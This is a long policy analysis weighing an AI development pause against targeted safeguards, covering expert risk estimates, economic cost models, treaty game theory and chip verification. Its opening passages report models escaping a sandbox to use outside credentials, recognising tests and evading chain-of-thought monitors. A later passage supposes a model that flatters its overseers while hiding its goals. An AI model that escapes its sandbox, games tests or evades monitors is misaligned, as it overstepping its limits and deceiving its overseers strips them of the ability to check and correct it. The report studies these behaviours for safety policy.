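Some test results are encouraging because newer models misbehaved less than earlier ones. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The UK government's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also tested the newest model before release. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model.

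However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, so part of the improvement could come from better recognition of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra evades them better in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These tests show that the models can evade monitors, but OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

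The companies' conclusions depend heavily on judgment. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported an earlier claim that the danger from its models automating research was very low. Written commitments are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve companies' measures against loss of control a median score of 6 per cent, though some companies have added safeguards since.

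The evidence for targeted measures is strongest for biological misuse. Many tests exist for loss of control, but the model's own behaviour can make the results misleading.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about a much wider range of dangers. They ran a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.

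The researchers used an existing classification of 24 risks.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security flaws in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
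| Human use of AI | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Concentration of power; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI safety and failures | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; the welfare of AI systems; interactions among many AI agents |

Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

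They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The next table shows how some of the largest risks changed between the two scenarios.

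| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Concentration of power | 18 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Misalignment | About 17 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Competitive races | 16.6 per cent | 7 per cent |

With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 also stayed above 10 per cent for environmental harm (12 per cent) and for inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). It was at least 5 per cent for all 24 risks.

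Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures. They did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If each of 24 catastrophes had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 71 per cent if they were independent, but 5 per cent if a single event caused them all. The categories also overlap, since a model that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under dangerous capabilities or weapons.

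The 5 per cent floor may be too high. It includes toxic content and unequal performance across groups, which seem unlikely to kill a million people by 2030. People who must divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each. The researchers also note that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates, of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

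Semafor reported the business-as-usual figures next to industry calls for a slowdown. But the study did not compare mitigations with a pause or examine which mitigations would work, and its scenario description was so short that experts may have imagined different policies. Still, the figures suggest that experts expect realistic measures to remove roughly half of the worst risks and leave a great deal of risk in place. Saeri and colleagues mention a moratorium as one possible response to a catastrophic danger that nobody can mitigate.

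### Coverage against precision

A targeted measure can greatly reduce one known risk, including the part from models already in use. A pause delays every risk from future models, including risks nobody has identified, but does little about models already released. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that current and near-frontier models already strain cyber defences and would still do so if progress stalled.

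This invented example compares a pause with targeted measures, using cumulative hazards over several years. The pause lasts one year, and what people learn in that year lowers every hazard from future models by a third. Relying on existing models for the extra year adds a hazard of 0.01.

| Risk | Hazard from released models | Hazard from future models | Share removed by targeted measures | Hazard left with targeted measures | Hazard left with a pause |
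|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.01 | 0.03 | 75 per cent | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Cyber misuse | 0.02 | 0.03 | 60 per cent | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Stolen models | 0.01 | 0.03 | 50 per cent | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Loss of control | 0.02 | 0.06 | 25 per cent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Unidentified risk | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 per cent | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Extra year of waiting | | | | | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.07 | 0.24 | | 0.21 | 0.24 |

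With neither policy, the total hazard is 0.31, or a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe. Targeted measures lower that chance to 19 per cent, and the pause lowers it to 21 per cent. Targeted measures do better, even though they don't reduce the unidentified risk, because they remove nearly half of the identified hazard.

The ranking reverses if the unidentified risk is large enough. If its hazard from future models were 0.18 instead of 0.09, both policies would leave a total of 0.30, and above 0.18 the pause would do better. Nobody can measure an unidentified risk, so people who agree on every other row can still reasonably prefer different policies.

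A pause by itself only postpones these hazards, so its advantage depends on research that also lowers the unidentified one. If a year of research lowered the identified hazards by a third but left the unidentified one unchanged, the total hazard after the pause would be 0.27, or a 24 per cent chance of catastrophe. A larger unidentified risk would then be no reason to prefer a pause, except that the catastrophe would come a year later.

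### The case for targeting

A targeted measure such as a biology classifier can block a dangerous request while the same model helps other people with accounting or software. Most users lose nothing, and the company keeps its income and its reason to cooperate. Targeting is therefore less disruptive than stopping development, at least when the classifiers are accurate. Biology classifiers are still crude. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, so scientists without special access bear much of the burden.

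Belrose's argument that researchers learn from advanced models also applies to everyday use. When criminals try new tricks, developers see which ones work. Defenders also benefit from new models. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to fix bugs in Firefox, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. A pause before Mythos 5.2 would have prevented the latest round, which roughly doubled the rate at which Mozilla found bugs.

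Learning from use works well when the first failures are small. A jailbreak that produces offensive text does little harm, but one that helps someone make a working pathogen could kill many people before anyone fixed the classifier. The case for learning from use is therefore stronger for ordinary cybercrime than for biological weapons or loss of control.

### Dangers nobody has listed

The main objection to targeting is that people can only target dangers they have identified. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the major risks of frontier AI as difficult to anticipate fully. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

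Companies have made few commitments to look for previously unknown risks. In the 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this measure, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, notes that this list of threats is not exhaustive.

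Supporters of targeting can answer that some measures, such as securing model weights, monitoring models and being able to shut them down, help against many dangers, including ones nobody has identified. In the example above, if such measures removed a fifth of the unidentified hazard, the total would fall from 0.21 to 0.19. Supporters can also argue that some unknown dangers will appear only when people use stronger models, though researchers could use a pause to test existing models for unexpected dangers.

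Another objection to targeted measures is that they can fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are independent, one request in a thousand gets past all three. But if a shared fault disables all three for one request in twenty, at least 50 in a thousand get through, and a fourth safeguard with the same fault would hardly help.

Several things could make many safeguards fail together. Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid every classifier. A model that can detect tests can look safer than it is in the results for every dangerous capability. Commercial rivalry can push a company to weaken all its safeguards at once, which is one reason the Delphi experts rated the risk from competitive races so highly.

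Developers can make their safeguards less likely to fail together by using ones that fail for different reasons and letting outsiders test each separately. When SecureBio switched off a model's classifiers, for example, it found that the training underneath was weak. Resilience measures, such as faster vaccine production, can limit the harm even when every safeguard on the model fails. Rivalry between developers is harder to fix, because a company under enough pressure to weaken its safeguards would also be under pressure to break a pause.

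## What does a moratorium cost, and can it raise the risk?

So far the harm from a pause has mostly been an assumed number, such as the 3 units in the example with Anna, Ben and Carla. A real moratorium could do harm in four ways, apart from losing the lead to rivals who don't stop. People would get the benefits of better AI later. Chips and ideas could pile up and let companies jump ahead afterwards. Safety researchers would have no stronger models to study, and a temporary ban might never end.

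### Benefits that come later

Stronger AI models might speed up the search for cures and raise incomes, and a pause delays both. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how large a one-off chance of human extinction people should accept in return for such benefits. In his example, AI raises the growth of consumption from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. He also assumes that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. Under these assumptions, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from six to seven times today's consumption.

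All future years, with later years counting for less, add up to a value of 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. AI is therefore worth using if the chance of extinction is below 4.9 per cent (1 − 325/341.7). If AI also halves the death rate, the value with AI rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 per cent. Longer lives add so much because, unlike extra money, they don't lose value as people get richer.

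Jones compares using AI with never using it, so his thresholds apply to a permanent ban. A temporary pause gives up much less. The next table shows how much of the total value people would lose to delays under his formulas, assuming AI would cause no catastrophe.

| Policy | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 0.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| Ten-year delay | 1.6 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
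| Permanent ban | 4.9 per cent | 29 per cent |

Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving AI and AI would halve the death rate. A one-year pause is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival to at least 90.6 per cent, and a ten-year pause if it raises it to at least 95.5 per cent. These results depend heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If an extra dollar is worth about half as much after consumption doubles, instead of a quarter, the acceptable risk when AI's only benefit is growth rises from 4.9 to 35 per cent. Jones also points out that poor people gain more from growth and would accept larger gambles, so they lose more from a delay.

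Pause advocates reply that people can keep using existing models. The customers-only pause in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would leave more compute for this. IFP, a US think tank, suggests moving compute and talent into new applications of existing AI if automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." He argues that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks.

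Advocates can also cite *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which notes that it may be best to delay AI while people can still lower the risk. Jones observes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. These figures justify spending a lot on a measure that reduces the risk, but they don't show that a pause would reduce it.

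Researchers could settle how much people would lose from a moratorium by finding out what is delaying the benefits of AI. A year without better models would delay few cures if there are already more promising drugs than clinical trials can test, but patients would wait nearly a year longer if drug developers are mainly short of good candidates.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

Halting training doesn't stop chip factories. Gan's equations imply that a company resuming after a year's pause with four times its old compute would make 18 months' worth of progress in about 11, so it would finish only five months later than it would have without the pause. It would pass through the upper half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies, in about two months instead of three.

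Gan's finding that even an idle early pause can lower risk relied on this catch-up, but opponents of a pause fear it. *Pause For Thought* argues that gradual progress lets developers find and fix problems in relatively simple models before they build much stronger ones. If hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress, the catch-up could cancel the benefit of the pause.

Companies might not catch up after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for similar jumps elsewhere and found none, though a reader replied on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, that progress in other technologies may have been limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also argues that impressive models attract more researchers, who speed up later progress.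 A pause would interrupt this, so companies would be less likely to return fully to the old trend.

Limits on chip production can prevent the jump if they keep the world's stock of suitable chips from growing. Discouraging new investment wouldn't be enough, because projects already under way would keep adding compute during a one-year pause. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, very large data centres typically take several years to build and a major factory upgrade takes about two. A legal limit on output would work sooner, but it would have to cover chips sold for other purposes if companies could later use them for training.

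Governments could instead limit what companies do with the extra chips after the pause. Gan calculates that a company resuming a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research, rather than half, to follow its original path. If a rule capped it at that share, there would be no jump, and the company could use the other chips for safety research or to serve customers. But the rule would have to stay in force after the pause, when companies would be keen to make up for lost time.

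Researchers may keep accumulating better training methods even if chips are limited. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checks how many past improvements in training methods researchers could have discovered under various compute caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, although caps 10 to 100 times below what frontier training used in 2025 might slow it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that new methods come from experiments that need compute. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. If that is right, limiting chips also slows the discovery of new methods. But the paper acknowledges that its assumption is contestable and that the assumption rules out runaway progress through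 software alone.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If that continued during a one-year pause while the stock of chips quadrupled, a company would resume with the equivalent of 14 times its old compute. If officials froze the stock of chips but let research on methods continue, it would still resume with the equivalent of 3.5 times as much.

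Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a small test of whether capabilities jump after a pause. If its next model is as strong as the old trend predicted for its release date, that would suggest companies can catch up after short pauses. If the model is still about six weeks behind the trend, there is less reason to worry about a jump. One model is noisy evidence, though, and a longer pause might end differently.

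### Safety research without stronger models

Belrose objected that researchers learn about safety mainly by experimenting on advanced models. When all developers pause, however, the stronger model and its danger both arrive later, and researchers still have the same amount of time to study it before the next one appears. Their work during the pause may be less productive, but they don't lose any learning they would have had without it.

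A jump after the pause changes this. In Gan's scenario, researchers gain twelve months with the old model but lose almost seven with newer ones, because the company moves through the later levels faster. If researchers learn 1.8 times as much from a month with the newer models as from a month with the old one, they end the period knowing no more than they would have without a pause. If the company moves the freed compute into safety research during the pause, that ratio would have to be 3.8 for the gain to disappear. So the case against pausing is much stronger when advanced models are far better for research and nobody controls the jump.

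People also learn from how customers use models. They could keep learning from existing models if only training stopped, but not if a moratorium took those models out of use. Under Gan's assumptions, losing those lessons could weaken a pause as much as stopping dedicated safety research would.

But people may learn less from everyday use than they think. Belrose saw the success of training models to behave well, such as by refusing racist requests, as a sign that safety research was going well. Other participants in the 2023 debate replied that a model might say nice things to people who have power over it while pursuing different goals. If so, millions of pleasant conversations would be weak evidence about loss of control, and researchers would lose little by waiting. Daniel Filan, another participant, also disputed that research before advanced models was useless, arguing that Bostrom's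 early work had got some things right and even described something like the direction of later research.

Researchers could test Belrose's objection by finding the oldest model on which each of the most useful recent safety findings can be reproduced. If most can be reproduced on models that were already a year old when the finding was made, researchers have enough to study during a one-year pause. If many appear only on the newest models, the objection is strong. Some probably do, since the latest Claude models identify situations as possible tests more often than earlier ones did.

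### A temporary ban that never ends

Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a pause could become permanent. Some past moratoria ended quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms), but bans on human cloning have lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for a planned three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. A government could even end an industry without banning it. Building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators can keep tightening their rules.

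In 2023 Barnett put the chance of an open-ended delay of more than ten years for advanced AI at between 10 and 50 per cent. That is a personal estimate of what society will do, and it does not give the odds that a particular six-month pause becomes permanent. His case against risking such a ban needs several premises:

- officials demand proof that new models are safe, and nobody can supply it, because a model might hide its intentions;
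- people who oppose AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs, help to keep the ban in place;
- the longer the pause lasts, the more people fear the jump that would follow it;
- governments can enforce the ban for decades;
- the ban does more harm than the AI it prevents.

The enforcement premise is the hardest to defend, and Barnett himself gives reasons to doubt it. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if a worldwide ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, the price might return to its old level within a decade. He concludes that a lasting ban would probably need a global police state. *Pause For Thought* calls the fear of world dictatorship silly, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them or that they don't work. But it notes that people a century ago would have been surprised at how thoroughly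 California has blocked housing construction.

Manheim doubted that governments would keep a policy that everyone agreed was irrelevant, although Barnett mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Setting a restart date in advance might help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A date alone is not enough, as Germany's three months show. Lawmakers could go further and make the pause expire unless they vote to renew it, but then it might expire while the danger remains.

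Even a modest chance that a short pause becomes permanent can account for most of its expected loss. In the table based on Jones, a one-year delay reduces total value by 0.6 per cent if AI would halve the death rate. If the pause had a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss would be 3.5 per cent, leaving aside any catastrophe that the permanent ban would prevent.

A permanent ban could also raise the risk of other disasters. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent. It puts the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50 per cent, mainly because of engineered pandemics and social decay. These are one blogger's guesses, but someone who shares them should consider a permanent ban riskier than AI.

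Barnett chose his examples to illustrate a possibility, so they don't show how often it happens. A fairer test would list past moratoria, however they ended, and compare those that lapsed automatically with those that somebody had to lift. It should also record who stood to gain from lifting them. AI has far more customers and investors than human cloning, which makes a lasting ban less likely, although nuclear power had influential supporters too.

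### Short pauses, long pauses and targeted measures

Even a short pause has some drawbacks. Governments have to define frontier models and set up inspections. Belrose expected companies to exploit loopholes in the definition, the least careful researchers to move to countries without a pause, and safety research to need official approval. Exempting safety research would remove the need for approval, if inspectors could tell it apart from capability research. Other drawbacks grow with each month of a pause, and targeted measures share some of them.

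| Cost | How it depends on length | Do targeted measures carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed benefits | Grows roughly in proportion | Yes, for the uses they block |
| Build-up of chips and ideas | Starts near zero and grows as chips and ideas arrive | Rarely, unless they limit AI research |
| Lost learning | Some at once, more as researchers exhaust existing models | Yes, where fewer people can use or study a model |
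| Permanence | Possible from the start, more likely as interests form around the ban | Yes, but for a narrower ban |

An overcautious biology classifier also delays cures, but it is easier to correct than a moratorium because one company can loosen it without waiting for a treaty or an act of Congress.

Some targeted measures can also cause a jump. Suppose companies limit how much their models help with AI research but keep buying chips and improving the models in other ways. When they lift the limit, stronger models will start doing that research all at once, with more compute than before.

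## Can a moratorium hold long enough to matter?

The calculations so far mostly assume that everyone who agrees to stop does so, but a developer that secretly carries on while its rivals wait could gain a great deal. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan illustrates this temptation using invented values for two rival countries, a leader and a follower.

Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the most advanced AI at another 4. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. If both pause, they share control equally and each expects 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that advances alone, without its rival finding out in time, expects 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

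| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Without monitoring, both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With Gan's other values unchanged, the temptation to cheat disappears once governments put the chance of catastrophe from a lone advance above 34 per cent, because cheating is then worth less than 2.5. Convincing governments of the danger could therefore partly replace inspections.

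### One company, one country or all of them

A company that pauses alone cannot slow its competitors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that such a company could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed for years ahead. A company probably needs the income from better models to pay for such commitments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies with Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

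Whether a country can pause alone depends on how fast foreign developers catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the answers of American models, use methods that American companies have proven and read published American research. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone without losing its lead. However, it examined delayed releases and limits on companies' inputs, and a complete halt would give China more time to catch up.

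Gan models a complete halt by the leader, with a follower that starts six months behind and catches up in 12 months. The follower closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month by copying, which at first accounts for 81 per cent of its progress, but copying slows as the gap narrows. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated the copying rate that would fit them, so the model doesn't independently confirm ChinaTalk's view.

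If all leading countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, and the pause can last longer than any one country's lead. But each country must be able to check that the others have paused. *Who Can Say No?* points out that rivals have agreed to such checks before, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

### Why an agreement has a clock

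Even if both countries comply, their agreement gets harder to sustain over time. In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, but because of diminishing returns, a country's research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating after two years can therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that cheats on the first day. It still copies at the old rate, so its catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74 months.

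The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the cheating country catches up. If it does, the cheating country gets 1.0, the value of a race, instead of 3.2. Since complying is worth 2.5, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if about two attempts in three would succeed. But as the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to work faster to reach 32 per cent, and Gan assumes that monitoring twice as fast costs twice as much.

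| Months of compliance | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months inspectors may take to discover cheating | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The value in the last column drops below 1.0 at month 18.9. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a violation, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

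Countries with similar resources have less time to react. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so no agreement is possible at Gan's usual monitoring cost. If the countries committed to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more. In the main example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5.

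These dates depend heavily on the invented values. Gan assumes governments believe that a race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but in his scenario it carries 80 per cent. If governments believed the higher figure, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart after discovering a violation, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. Fear of AI can therefore weaken an agreement as well as strengthen it. Safety research during the pause would make a race less dangerous, and the threat would become credible after 6.1 months, so the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

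In the model, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff period first after restarting on schedule. Overtaking the leader is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for cyberattacks or military pressure.

### What a longer pause would achieve

Gan also calculates the chance of catastrophe if countries keep their promises. In this scenario, the pauses begin at the start of the takeoff period, and the leader moves its freed compute into safety research.

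| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80 per cent |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29 per cent |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27 per cent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7 per cent |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3 per cent |

Having the follower join a 12-month pause lowers the risk by only two percentage points. An agreement is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause, since a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead.

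A leader that pauses alone can gain time by making its work harder to copy or by slowing the growth of the follower's research capacity. If better security halved the rate of copying, the leader could pause for 15.2 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 18 per cent. If restrictions on chip exports, for instance, halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, the leader could pause for 13.4 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 24 per cent.

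The low figures for long pauses depend on the assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. If the follower instead goes through its own dangerous period, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a race. The follower is more dangerous in this model because it learns only half as much about safety from its research. If only the leader pauses, sharing safety research could cut the chance of catastrophe from 94 to 47 per cent, provided the follower adopts half of the leader's progress.

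As before, Gan takes the 18-month takeoff period and the 75 per cent risk for one developer from the AI Futures Project's judgments. He assumes how compute grows, how danger rises with capability, and that the follower's safety research is weaker. He chose the national values and the cost of monitoring purely for illustration. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead, mutual pauses of 24 and 36 months leave risks of 26 and 10 per cent. A longer pause helps in both versions, but the model cannot support using the 2.3 per cent figure as a forecast.

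### What inspectors can see

How hard it is to monitor a moratorium depends on what a cheating country has to hide. New chips are the easiest to count. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large and complex. In the worst case, governments could halt chip production.

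*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that chips already sold are harder to trace. Owners could declare them, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

Inspectors then have to establish what the known chips are doing. Companies use similar chips for training models and for inference (running finished models). *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out standards for being confident that a data centre supposedly doing inference is not training a model. Checks might have to account for more than 95 per cent of all computation, for example, or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

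Research into better methods is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could run forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster of chips and use the results in larger training runs on declared chips. Classifiers could search declared chips for models doing forbidden research. But a model needs relatively few chips to run, so inspectors could be confident of finding such models only if they monitored virtually every cluster.

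### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause that would rely less on watching what people do with their chips and more on what the chips can do. The economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday are among them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint carried in English, call it a "hardwired pause" and think it could last a decade or more. It would work roughly like this:

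1. The United States and China agree to pause, on condition that each can verify the other's compliance.
2. Inspectors find and register the vast majority of existing chips that can train frontier models, and check that nobody uses them for forbidden training.
3. Governments stop the production of training-capable chips by controlling factories, lithography machines and materials such as rare earths.
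4. Factories make inference-only chips instead. These restrict operations that training needs, and some have one approved model's weights built into their circuits.
5. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones arrive.

Customers could keep using AI during a pause. Chips built for a single model are rarely attractive today because a better model soon replaces it, but during a pause a model would stay current for years. Scientists might also keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed facilities for declared research.

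To enforce the pause, governments would have to detect undeclared chips, forbidden production and large training runs disguised as something else. Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and says that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. Chips are expensive, and companies leave records when they buy them or deduct their cost from taxes. A project large enough to advance the frontier would therefore be very hard to hide at present.

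The first years would be difficult because the old chips would still be in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing existing hardware usually takes longer. Until the old chips are replaced, the hardwired pause would depend on the same inspection methods as any other pause, which Fithian acknowledges researchers are still developing.

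Later, better training methods could make cheating easier. Suppose the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of 3.5 a year, the recent rate mentioned earlier. If training a model like Astra takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 2,300 after three years and 190 after five. After ten years, a single chip would be enough. Even if a shortage of chips for experiments slowed this progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, about 1,700 chips would be enough after ten years.

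The pause would not necessarily fail as soon as these numbers got small, because a country that secretly trained another Astra would gain little over rivals that already had it. But the same progress would also shrink the training run for a stronger model. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post about *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every such policy may break down once training runs become too small to police. Cheating developers could also spread their chips across many sites. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over ordinary internet connections between continents, though frontier models are far larger.

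Existing models could still think up better methods on inference-only chips, but it would be harder to test those methods and use them to train a new model. The companies behind the approved models could also become monopolists, as Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge. The hardwired pause still has a big advantage under Gan's model, in which time runs out because compute for research keeps growing. Under a hardwired pause, the supply of training-capable chips would shrink.

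### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends a different kind of delay. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action, but the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI progress slowly to the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

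The countries keep adding compute in the years before the pause but hold back progress in training methods. They also make AI research transparent, so that outsiders can judge its dangers and each government can see what the other is doing. Inspectors would have to spend years looking for and finding undeclared chips, training outside the audited clusters and secret research, with AI models far more capable than today's.

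If compute kept growing during the five-year pause, cooperation could break down well before the pause ended. In Gan's main example, it lasts 18.9 months, or 25.5 months with matched safety research. Gan does not conclude that Plan A would fail, since cheaper monitoring or a stronger common interest could make cooperation last longer, but the plan needs much better inspection.

A sudden discovery would also be dangerous. In the discussion of the announcement, one commenter argued that researchers might find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Under Plan A, the world would then have plenty of chips to use it on. The commenter wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge, but the project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not stop the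 two governments, which would both know the method and could each use it without telling the other.

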